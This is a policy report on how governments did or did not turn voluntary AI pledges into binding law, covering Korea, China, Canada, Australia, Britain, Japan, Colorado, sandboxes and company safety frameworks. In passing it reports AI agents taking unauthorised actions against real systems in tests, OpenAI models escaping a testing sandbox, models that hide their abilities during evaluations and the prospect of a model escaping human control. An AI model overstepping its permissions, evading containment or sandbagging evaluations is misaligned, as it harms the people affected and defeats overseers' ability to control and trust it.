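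The ministry has interpreted "high-impact" narrowly. It considers whether a person makes the final decision, and when the act took effect, its main current example was highly automated vehicles, which drive themselves without a human ready to take over. A hiring tool might therefore fall outside the rules if a manager approves its recommendations, even though a manager who approves every one provides very little oversight. The EU's high-risk rules are harder to avoid this way, because a tool that ranks job applicants usually counts as high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision.

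Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models throughout their life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. This is stronger than California's disclosure duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier developer of their own and reports no binding duty outside the EU for developers to evaluate their models. Article 32 comes close to such a duty, since a company can hardly assess a model's risks without testing it, but it does not name any tests or require an outside evaluator.

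Very few models fall under the article. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, the same as in American state laws. The system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. The ministry initially said that no Korean model qualified. The act also applies to foreign companies whose activities affect Korean users, so in practice the article covers a few American developers.

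The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and it covers three offences: failing to tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a representative in Korea when the act requires one, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A developer that skips the risk assessment in Article 32 can therefore be fined only if the ministry investigates and orders it to comply, and it then refuses. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, until January 2027, and to investigate only in exceptional cases such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

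### The two paths compared

China's fines are no more likely to deter companies than South Korea's. A company that breaks the rules on recommendation algorithms can be fined at most 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, and the final measures on generative AI set no fine of their own and refer to other laws. The Chinese rules have more force because the regulator can keep a service from the public, whereas the Korean ministry has to find a violation after the product is on sale. If South Korea wanted Article 32 to influence a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, requiring the risk assessment before release would probably do more than raising the fine tenfold.

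South Korea's single statute puts most of companies' duties in one place, and elected legislators debated it. It also covers AI systems that no regulator has singled out. China's narrow measures are quicker, but they leave gaps between products. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes CAC as keeping its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks instead of rushing out new binding law. When CAC does regulate, it still tends to target a specific product. For example, a recent regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and sets conditions for other companion services, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

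The paths also differ in how easily a safety duty could be added later. The Korean government can change the computing threshold by decree, but new offences or higher fines need an amendment to the act. In China, TC260 took 14 months to turn its chatbot requirements from a technical document into a national standard, and the filing system enforced them throughout. A test for loss of control could follow the same route, and officials could remove it just as quietly. The Interim Measures exempt models that Chinese companies use only internally, so the test would not cover them, even though a model could try to escape human control before being released to the public.

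## Where were binding AI rules planned and then dropped?

China and South Korea gave legal force to part of their earlier guidance, while other governments planned to do the same and then changed course. Canada let its AI bill lapse, Australia abandoned a plan for mandatory rules, and Britain has yet to pass a law its government promised in 2024. In Japan, lawmakers in the ruling party drafted duties for developers, but the law that followed only asks companies to cooperate. The US state of Colorado enacted strict rules and replaced them before they took effect.

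### Canada's code and the lapsed act

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. ChatGPT came out that November, and in September 2023 ministers issued a voluntary code to cover generative AI until the act was in force. The Government of Canada's announcement, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), called the code a "critical bridge" to the legislation. In the first version of the code's web page, *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023), the industry department, ISED, asked firms to apply the code's measures "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA.

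In November 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, sent a parliamentary committee the duties he wanted to add to AIDA for general-purpose systems (Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, 2023). These duties closely followed the voluntary code.

| Subject | Voluntary code | Draft duties in AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check before release | Third-party audits of systems meant for the public | A qualified third party assesses whether the developer has met its duties |
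| Risk | Assess foreseeable harm and reduce it | The same, with tests of whether the safeguards work |
| AI-generated content | Offer a free and reliable way to detect it | "Best efforts" to make it identifiable |
| Capabilities and limitations | Publish them | Publish them in plain language |
| Incidents | Keep a database | Report serious incidents |
| Training data | Publish a description of the types used | Keep records |

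Canada's draft would have required an outside assessor to finish checking a system before it first went on the market, a stronger check than anything American states have since enacted. Illinois will require a yearly audit. The draft's duties did not cover systems that a company used only for research and development, a gap that China's rules share.

Champagne told the committee that delay would leave AI unregulated "for many more years" and make Canada less attractive to investors. Bill C-27 had been in committee since April 2023 and was still there on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The suspension ended C-27 and every other unfinished government bill.

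AIDA died for a reason that had little to do with AI, but the next government could have reintroduced it. The Liberals won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, who appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* reports that Solomon described Bill C-27 as "not gone" but wanted to avoid "over-indexing" on regulation, and feared that other countries would "leapfrog" Canada. He also called it a waste of time to design a purely Canadian solution after a long consultation. During the earlier consultation on the bill, the government met 216 businesses and industry groups but only nine civil society groups, by one academic's count.

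In June 2026 the government released a national strategy that contained no plans for AI-specific regulation. It instead offered companies a voluntary certification programme, according to the law professor Michael Geist (2026) in *AI for All, Details to Follow*. A privacy bill followed the same month, and Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* confirms that it includes nothing like AIDA.

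The voluntary code remains in place. Its list of signatories grew from 14 in November 2023 to 46, according to ISED, but OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic are not among them. The list includes Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models, along with Mastercard and the body that regulates estate agents in Quebec. The code's page no longer mentions coming regulation, so the code is no longer presented as a step towards a particular law.

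Companies may soon face other duties. Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce harmful content and have protocols for users in crisis, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The privacy bill would create a regulator able to impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026). These bills mainly concern personal data and harmful content and would not replace the outside assessment that AIDA would have required before release.

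### Australia's two sets of guardrails

Australia designed its voluntary code to prepare companies for binding rules. On 5 September 2024 the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", such as testing systems, keeping records and letting people challenge decisions. On the same day it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. The first nine were nearly identical to the voluntary ones. The tenth replaced a request that companies consult the people their systems affect with a required assessment to certify that they had complied with the other nine.

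A company that followed the standard would therefore have been nearly ready for the law. But the government had not decided what form the law would take. The paper offered three options: amending existing statutes one by one, passing a framework law that would change several of them together, or writing a single AI act.

Ed Husic, the industry minister behind both texts, lost his cabinet post after his party won the May 2025 election. That August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until reviews had found gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 dropped them, stating that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks", as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*.

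The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* interprets Australia's light-touch approach as a way to speed up investment. Critics in the University of Melbourne's *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released* describe the guardrails as "officially abandoned" and think the decision is out of step with public opinion.

Privacy and consumer law still apply to AI companies in Australia, and the government intends to clarify such technology-neutral laws where needed, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a National AI Plan*. A new AI Safety Institute monitors and tests models. In October 2025, before the National AI Plan came out, the government condensed the voluntary standard's ten guardrails into new guidance with six practices.

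### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Leading developers had already agreed voluntarily at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their models, and companies had promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make these agreements binding and to give the government's AI Safety Institute more independence.

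The bill did not appear. In February 2025 Labour figures told the press that ministers had delayed it to align with the Trump administration and feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month the government also renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. By June Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, the subject of a long fight between the Commons and the Lords. This delayed the bill until the next parliamentary session at the earliest.

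The first session of the current UK Parliament ended in the spring of 2026 without a government AI bill. A bill introduced since then would be unlikely to take effect before 2027, so in late 2026 British law still does not require frontier developers to keep their safety commitments. Regulators apply five general principles from a 2023 policy paper under the laws they already enforce, such as those on data protection, competition and online safety.

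The same manifesto sentence promised to regulate developers and to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. In 2025 Parliament made it an offence to create such images of adults without their consent. The deepfakes had identifiable victims, no large company argued against the ban, and it didn't require anyone to decide how to test a model.

### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan came closest to copying the White House pledges of 2023 into law. In February 2024, lawmakers from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a bill for developers of the largest models. It would have required them to test their models with internal and external experts, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and report what their models can and cannot do. Companies that failed to comply would have faced penalties.

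Japan's government chose a different approach. Its expert council concluded around the end of 2024 that the country should combine existing laws with voluntary guidelines, because it lagged in developing and using AI and heavy regulation could make this worse. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Ministers said they wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI.

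The act places a legal duty on companies, which "must cooperate" with government measures on AI, but it doesn't define cooperation or set a penalty for refusing it. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance and advice. The detailed expectations remain in the *AI Guidelines for Business*, a voluntary text that two ministries published in April 2024. Only the mildest part of the lawmakers' draft, on information and cooperation, has any equivalent in the act.

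### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's legislature passed an AI act in May 2024 that required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Companies using such systems needed a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments. The act drew on NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. A company that followed the framework, or an equivalent such as the international standard ISO 42001, had a defence if it found and fixed a violation itself. Texas later adopted a similar defence.

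Governor Jared Polis signed the act but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, because he worried about its impact on innovation. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the act to 30 June 2026. President Trump singled it out for criticism in his December 2025 order against state AI laws. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state.

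In May 2026 the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one that applies from 1 January 2027. It requires companies to tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in an important decision about them, and to explain an unfavourable result. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

These rights are useful to someone who has been refused a loan, but the new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the compulsory risk programme. A company no longer has to look for bias before anyone complains, and a rejected applicant rarely has the data to show that a system treats a whole group worse. The law also drops the safe harbour from those duties, which was one of the few legal reasons for a Colorado firm to follow the NIST framework. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies.

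### Elections, Washington and investors

The same party governed before and after the change of policy in Canada, Australia and Colorado, and Britain's 2024 election brought in the government that promised binding rules, so elections explain less of these reversals than they seem to. In Canada and Australia, a change of minister probably mattered more. Champagne and Husic had each spent more than a year on their plans, and their successors could drop the plans without contradicting themselves.

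American pressure is harder to assess, because ministers seldom give it as a reason. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in February Vice-President JD Vance warned governments at the Paris summit against tightening rules on American technology companies. That June, Canada withdrew a tax on large digital companies after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Canada was therefore willing to give up a technology measure under pressure, though Solomon had already given competitiveness as the reason for his change of approach. The evidence of American influence is strongest for Britain and Colorado, and weak for Japan, whose advisers had settled on a light approach before Trump took office.

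The fear of losing investment came up in every case. Yet Champagne had argued for passing AIDA because investors dislike not knowing what the rules will be. Both arguments can be right, since a strict law adds costs and an unfinished one adds uncertainty. Canada fared poorly by that standard, because its companies spent two and a half years preparing for a law that never passed and still don't know what may replace it.

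### The case for relying on existing law

The governments' main argument was that most harm from AI is already illegal. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether a person or a program makes the decision, and regulators that know an industry can judge its AI products better than a new AI agency could. Under Australia's plan, the government could also update laws "case by case" as gaps appeared. Solomon said in June 2026 that Canada's government had the tools it needed to address the issues undermining public trust in AI (The Logic, 2026). A middle-sized country also has little to gain from unusual rules that foreign developers can avoid by withholding their products. Geist, who wants more regulation than Solomon does, thinks Canada was justified in scrapping its EU-style act because the EU has struggled to implement its own and few other countries have followed it.

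This argument holds for products that have a regulator. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) quotes Solomon's example from November 2026 that nobody can "develop an AI medical device and just release it". But AIDA would not have regulated medical devices, which Champagne's 2023 draft expressly excluded because Canada's health regulator already approved them before sale. The dropped duties would have applied to systems that no existing regulator checked, including general-purpose models.

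At the same Vancouver press conference, Solomon acknowledged the risk from frontier models, calling the possibility that a system "goes rogue" a real concern. His response was another C$50 million for Canada's AI Safety Institute, research by Yoshua Bengio on safer designs, and a proposed international board for testing models and reporting incidents. These measures could improve what governments know about the risk, but none of them imposes obligations on developers.

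Jurisdictions often rely on existing law. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI in their twenty jurisdictions were in binding law, and that four in five of the bodies responsible for them had mandates older than the technology. Prohibitions covered uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so authorities usually have to wait until someone misuses it. Almost none of the evaluation bodies could act on what they found. According to the same paper, Britain's institute recorded nineteen cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten test runs, but it has no legal power to keep a model off the market.

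That leaves voluntary codes to cover the gap. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their 2023 pledges, and the average score was 53%. Some companies may do more than they publish, but a government that relies on a code has no way to find out.

Countries without their own rules may still benefit from Europe's, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. This adds little cost because the expensive part is building the model. On the other view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate version for each market would cost too much, so every country gets the safer model. The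 second view is more plausible for safeguards built into a model during training than for filters that a company can switch on by country, or for incident reports, which signatories to the code owe to the EU's AI Office and not to the Canadian or Australian governments.

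## What happens to sandbox rules when the trial ends?

A government that isn't ready to pass binding rules on AI can test them in a regulatory sandbox, where a few companies accept conditions in return for a temporary exemption. Britain's financial regulator opened the first sandbox in 2016, for new financial products. Sandboxes are meant to turn soft law into hard law carefully, by letting legislators see how a condition works before they impose it on everyone. Trials have produced few general laws, however, and some of the laws that did follow drew little on the trials' results.

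### How a trial works

Utah's sandbox is easy to follow because a statute sets out the procedure and the state publishes its agreements. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies. To get one, a company must show that it has the technical skill and money to run the trial responsibly, and a plan to monitor and reduce the risk. It must also show that the likely benefit to consumers may outweigh that risk and that the trial is suitably limited in size and length. The agency that regulates the field must sign the agreement too.

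The agreement states which rule the state will relax, how far the trial can go and what safeguards the company must use. FindLaw reproduces the original 2024 wording, which required only those terms. In 2026 the legislature also required the agreement to state what the company must tell consumers and what it must report to the office.

Supervision usually loosens as the trial goes on. In Utah's pilots of AI prescription refills, a physician at first reviews every refill the AI recommends. A company that meets its benchmarks can then send refills straight to a pharmacist, if the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy approves. Companies report monthly, and the office must audit them. Conditions can also tighten. Doctronic originally qualified for the looser phase after 250 refills in total. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company now needs 250 for each group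 of medicines, and the office has removed two drugs from its list.

A Utah trial lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, for a maximum of three years. Lawmakers can then write the trial's conditions into general law, so that every company has to meet them. They can instead abolish the old rule without adopting the conditions, which makes the exemption permanent. If they do nothing, the trial lapses and the old rule applies again.

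Making the exemption permanent is the riskiest option for safety. A trial in which physicians check every prescription shows that the AI and the physicians are safe together, which is weak evidence that the AI is safe alone. Letting the exemption lapse is safer in that respect, but it can shut down a useful product, and the public learns nothing unless somebody publishes the results.

### Utah's chatbot trial and its chatbot law

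The office chose mental health as its first subject in 2024. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Business and Labor Interim Committee Briefing* (2024) reports a survey of licensed professionals in which 15% said clients used AI tools for their mental health and 5% said clients had reported harm from them. The office negotiated its first agreement, with ElizaChat, a Utah company whose app offers emotional support to teenagers through their schools.

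ElizaChat's main legal worry was that its app might amount to therapy, which only licensed professionals can offer. The agreement gave the company 30 days to correct such a lapse, according to TechBuzz News (2024), and required it to connect affected users with licensed therapists. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* page lists the other safeguards, including parental consent and regular reports to the state.

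The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), enacted in March 2025 as HB 452, covers chatbots that offer something like therapy. Part of it binds every supplier, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The rest is a voluntary safe harbour, which gives a supplier a defence against charges of practising without a licence if it files a written safety policy with the state, follows it and documents how it built the chatbot.

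| Condition in the ElizaChat trial | HB 452 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to AI | Required before first use, after seven days away and whenever a user asks | Kept |
| Explain the app's limitations | Part of the optional policy | Moved to non-binding text |
| Protect and anonymise data | No selling or sharing of health information or users' messages, with exceptions; no duty to anonymise | Narrowed |
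| Detect distress and alert trusted adults | Optional policy includes responses to risk of harm, without mentioning trusted adults | Moved to non-binding text |
| Begin with trusted testers and expand gradually | Optional policy includes testing before release and regularly afterwards | Moved to non-binding text |
| Connect users with therapists if the app strays into therapy | None | Dropped |
| Parental consent and limits on topics | None | Dropped |
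| Report regularly to the state on safety and outcomes | None | Dropped |
| 30 days to correct accidental therapy | Lasting defence for suppliers that follow a filed policy | Exemption made permanent, with conditions |

Some of these losses are reasonable. The pilot served teenagers at school, while the law also covers adults, who don't need a parent's consent. But legislators could have kept the consent requirement for minors. The end of reporting matters more, because the state now learns how the chatbots perform only when something goes wrong and somebody complains.

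HB 452 also falls short of what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024). The report included a rule that chatbots put users' wellbeing ahead of engagement among the general consumer protections, but in the law it is one of 15 items in the optional policy. The office wanted a third-party safety audit as a condition of the safe harbour, but the law calls for regular reviews that "may include internal or external audits". The law omits a proposed duty of care towards customers. It also gives companies less protection than the office had suggested, because the defence covers only breaches of licensing law and not certain negligence claims.

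The optional policy does contain one demanding standard, which requires the supplier to test that its chatbot poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, quoted in MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025), praised this for comparing AI with human practice instead of perfection. It is a better benchmark than California's frontier law offers, because a company could clearly fail it. However, the supplier designs and runs the test itself, and the harm done by ordinary therapy is hard to measure.

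The trial probably taught legislators little. The state announced the ElizaChat agreement on 2 December 2024, and AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025) dates the bill's proposal to 10 February 2025. That left ten weeks to learn from an app that was starting with trusted testers. The office had also planned to make its recommendations by October, before it signed any agreement.

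The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* says the agreement and talks with stakeholders helped shape the law. The negotiations may well have helped, because they showed the office where licensing law worried developers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* page credits "research and stakeholder engagement" and doesn't mention trial results.

### South Korea's thousand exemptions

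South Korea has run a much larger programme since January 2019, separately from its AI Basic Act. In the early years, companies could get a two-year exemption and renew it for two more. The government planned longer periods from 2026, according to Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Accelerated and Startup Criteria Eased* (2025). Ministries are supposed to change the rule if the product proves safe.

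Few early sandbox approvals had led to completed rule changes. Lee's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation* reported in April 2020 that the government had approved 227 cases. It had finished changing the rules for nine of them, partly changed them for 18 and was preparing changes for 64. By July 2024 there were 1,266 approvals and apparently 308 regulatory improvements, or roughly one improvement for every four approvals, according to Asia Economy's *Operation of Private Mediation Body to Resolve Regulatory Sandbox 'Delays in Review'*. The share of approvals that led to a change could be higher, because one new rule can settle many similar cases.

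These totals cover all sectors, including finance and smart cities. The government counts approvals by programme, not by technology, so the totals don't show how many involved AI or robots. One that did was in June 2026, when the industry ministry approved AI-powered robots for inspecting aircraft. The ministry expects the robots to cut inspection time from 8–12 hours to less than one, according to Herald Business.

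Delivery robots in South Korea have gone from trial to law. Korean traffic law used to treat them as vehicles and keep them off pavements. In late 2019 the sandbox let the robot maker Robotis test one on pavements in Seoul with a person walking beside it. In 2023 South Korea changed its traffic and robot laws so that any company's robots can use pavements if they pass a safety certification, stay within weight and speed limits and carry insurance. The new rules don't require an attendant, and certification and insurance serve some of the same purpose.

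Disputes between ministries have also held up other robots. *Care Robots* (Yun, 2026) reports that officials took four months to decide whether care robots were medical or welfare devices. The law allows 30 days to process an application, but disagreements between agencies have delayed some for more than a year. Applications to the information technology programme fell from 110 to 67 in two years. Critics complain that ministries keep approving similar or identical projects instead of changing the rule. By the second or third approval the ministry presumably has the evidence it needs to decide on a rule change, so a further exemption mostly postpones that decision.

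Companies worry that a successful trial will end before there is a new law to operate under. Moon reported this concern in *Government*, alongside a survey in which more than 90% of participants were satisfied with the programme. South Korea has responded by letting some exemptions continue until the ministry finishes revising the rule. This is fairer to companies, but it removes the deadline that was supposed to force a decision.

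### Britain's safety drivers

Britain's 2015 code of practice told companies how to test driverless vehicles responsibly. It was not strictly a sandbox, because it relaxed no law. The transport department had concluded that testing on public roads was already legal as long as a driver or remote operator was ready to take control. The code was voluntary, but the department warned that ignoring it could count against a company in court.

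Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act nine years later, in May 2024. It lets the government authorise vehicles to drive themselves if they can do so safely and legally. The act's safety principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

| Subject | 2015 code | 2024 act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Must be ready to take over at any time | A "user-in-charge" must respond to a request to take over, but need not watch the road; some vehicles need nobody aboard and have a licensed operator instead | Narrowed |
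| Data recording | Record speed, steering, braking, sensor data and whether the vehicle was driving itself | Government can require companies to collect and share data; regulations supply the details | Kept in principle |
| Incidents | Give data to the authorities on request and cooperate with investigations | Reporting duties through regulations; official inspectors investigate; withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime | Kept and strengthened |

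The requirement for a safety driver had to end eventually, because the trials were meant to find out whether cars could do without one. Under the act, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and the company behind the technology is responsible instead. Data recording and incident investigation also became more important, because when nobody is watching the road, records are often the only way to find out what happened.

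Here too, it's hard to say how much the trials contributed. The act mostly follows a joint review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and held three public consultations. The reviewers heard from companies that had run trials, but their main question was who should be legally responsible when nobody is driving. A trial with a safety driver can't answer that, because the safety driver is responsible. The government planned to fully implement the act in the second half of 2027, and in June 2025 it promised small driverless taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026.

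### Spain's pilot and the EU's new deadline

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The sandboxes are mainly meant to help companies comply with the Act, and an authority can't waive the Act's requirements as Utah can waive a licensing rule. A company agrees a plan with the authority, which may include testing in real conditions. If it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it can't be fined for breaching the Act during the trial, though it remains liable for any damage. When the trial ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies.

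Spain started before the Act was final. It presented a pilot with the European Commission in 2022 and set the rules by royal decree in November 2023, taking the requirements for high-risk systems from a draft of the Act. It selected 12 systems for the pilot in April 2025. The pilot reversed the usual order because its conditions came from the law, and it was meant to show companies how to meet them. Its main product was a set of 16 useful but non-binding practical guides, which Spain published in December 2025.

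Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes, the day that duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to begin. A company could have entered a sandbox to prepare for rules that already applied to it. The European Union later amended the law, moving the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027 and postponing those duties to December 2027. Companies now get at least four months to prepare, which is still short for a trial. The amendments also let the Commission's AI Office run its own sandbox, mainly for systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models and for AI in the largest online platforms.

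Each authority must report yearly on its sandbox and on any lessons for revising the Act. The first report is due a year after the sandbox opens, so in countries that use the whole extension it will arrive after the hiring and credit-scoring duties begin. It could still influence later amendments.

### Do lawmakers use the evidence?

Regulators learn more from trials than legislators do. Doctronic's conditions changed within months, and Utah's medical board has pressed the state's sandbox office about how it supervises the prescribing pilots. A sandbox office can respond by amending a contract, while a legislature has to find time for a bill, and the pilot may end first. Utah's office must report its findings and recommended laws to legislators every November, which should help. But two years after the ElizaChat agreement, the office's page on ElizaChat describes the safeguards and gives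 no results.

Trials are also too small to detect rare harms. If reviewers found no serious errors in 250 refills, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of cases to get a 95% upper limit. That would be far too high for a service that handled thousands of prescriptions. The change to Doctronic's terms was sensible for the same reason. Some of the pilots' lists include about 200 medicines, so 250 refills would average barely more than one per medicine.

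Regulators therefore have reason to use trials for questions that trials can answer, such as whether users understand a disclosure, how often an AI disagrees with a physician, or whether a company can deliver its reports on time. A regulator could also publish in advance what result would justify changing the law, and commit to making a recommendation by a fixed date. South Korea's repeated approvals suggest that without such a commitment, evidence can go unused for years.

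### Do sandboxes favour the companies they admit?

A company in a sandbox can sell a product that its rivals can't. Asia Economy's *Regulatory Exemptions Boost Company Sales by KRW 1.9 Billion* reports that 518 South Korean companies that got exemptions through the chamber of commerce increased their sales by 980 billion won, or about 1.9 billion won each on average. The chamber runs the scheme and wants it to grow, and some of those sales might have happened anyway, but companies wouldn't apply if the exemption had no value. In Utah, an agreement covers one named company and one product, so a competitor with an identical app has to negotiate its own.

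Admitted companies may also influence the rules that follow. When Utah's office was new, a supporter quoted by TechBuzz News (2024) said that the more companies showed the state, "the better opportunity we have to shape policy". Sandboxes exist partly for this purpose, because the state needs to learn from companies that have built the product. But a company may recommend safeguards that it already has and that its competitors would find expensive.

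Utah's experience gives this objection limited support. HB 452 applies to all suppliers, any of which can use the safe harbour, and ElizaChat accepted conditions that were mostly stricter than those its competitors now face. About 72% of the Korean companies were small firms or startups, and the EU's planned central sandbox will give smaller companies priority, so the benefits don't go mainly to dominant firms either.

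Favouritism is a bigger problem when a trial never ends in a decision. A temporary advantage for the company that takes the risk of going first is easy to defend, and it disappears once a general rule opens the market to everyone. If the regulator keeps renewing exemptions one company at a time, access depends on which companies have the patience and lawyers to apply.

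## Do companies keep voluntary pledges, and do they obey the laws that follow?

Comparing pledges with statutes shows how much of a promise became binding, but not what companies did before the law required it or whether they do more now. A weak law that companies obey can change their behavior more than a strong promise they ignore, so the baseline for judging a law is how well companies kept the promise when it was voluntary.

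### The 2023 pledges at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies that signed the White House pledges an average score of 53% for keeping them. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions that follow the pledges' wording, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

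Scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. For six of the eight pledges, at least one company got full marks, so most of the pledges were feasible and companies could show they had kept them.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17% on the three questions about this pledge, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. California later turned the pledge into a duty to describe security practices, which is a sensible first step when the public can't tell whether most companies have any.

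But a company can score zero because it disclosed nothing, even if it kept the pledge. Only one of the eight pledges required public reporting, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail. Some signatories also train few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

High scores can also mislead, because a company gets the same point for a week of outside testing as for six months. It also gets credit for things it was doing before it signed, so the scores can't show whether the pledges changed anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish what they did about each pledge, for example six months after signing, partly so that this question can be answered.

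OpenAI's top score didn't show that it could control its models, because none of the 30 questions covered whether a company could contain a model during testing. OpenAI failed to do that in 2026.

### Scorecards for the Seoul commitments

Later scorecards have many of the same limits. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which grades companies on the safety frameworks they promised in May 2024. Whether a company published a framework at all is easy to check. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by the end of 2025, and some of those were late. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

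The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has a panel of experts grade AI developers using public documents and the companies' survey answers. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got a D or slightly lower. The exact grades deserve less weight than the specific findings, because the institute campaigns for stricter regulation and a company that ignores the survey gives the panel less evidence to credit.

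The index's 2026 edition, which covered nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. These were the strongest of the Seoul promises, and legislators in three states had declined to make them compulsory.

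Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six cases of AI governance, including sentencing software in American courts and the EU's AI Act, and rated developers' voluntary commitments weakest in institutional design. The ratings are one analyst's, but the paper's test for accountability is useful. It requires that outsiders can see what a company does, that a competent body can make the company justify itself, and that the same body can impose consequences. Scorecards help with the first requirement, to the extent that companies publish information, but not with the other two.

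### How the promises changed

A company can also stay in compliance with a pledge by rewriting it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the main documents in which these companies define dangerous capabilities and the safeguards those capabilities require. The companies revised all three during 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Document | Change | Effect |
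|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework | Persuasion is no longer one of the severe risks it tracks | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework | OpenAI will study new risks, such as models that hide their abilities during tests | Slightly tighter |
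| May 2025 | Anthropic's policy | Security for more dangerous models need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing weights | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework | Harmful manipulation becomes a tracked risk | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy | A conditional statement about delaying development replaces the promise to pause | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy | Anthropic will publish regular reports on its models' risks | Tighter |

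Anthropic made its security standard easier to meet days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet it. The timing looks bad. But very few companies could stop a skilled insider with legitimate access, and a narrower promise that Anthropic could keep may have been more honest than a broad one it would have broken.

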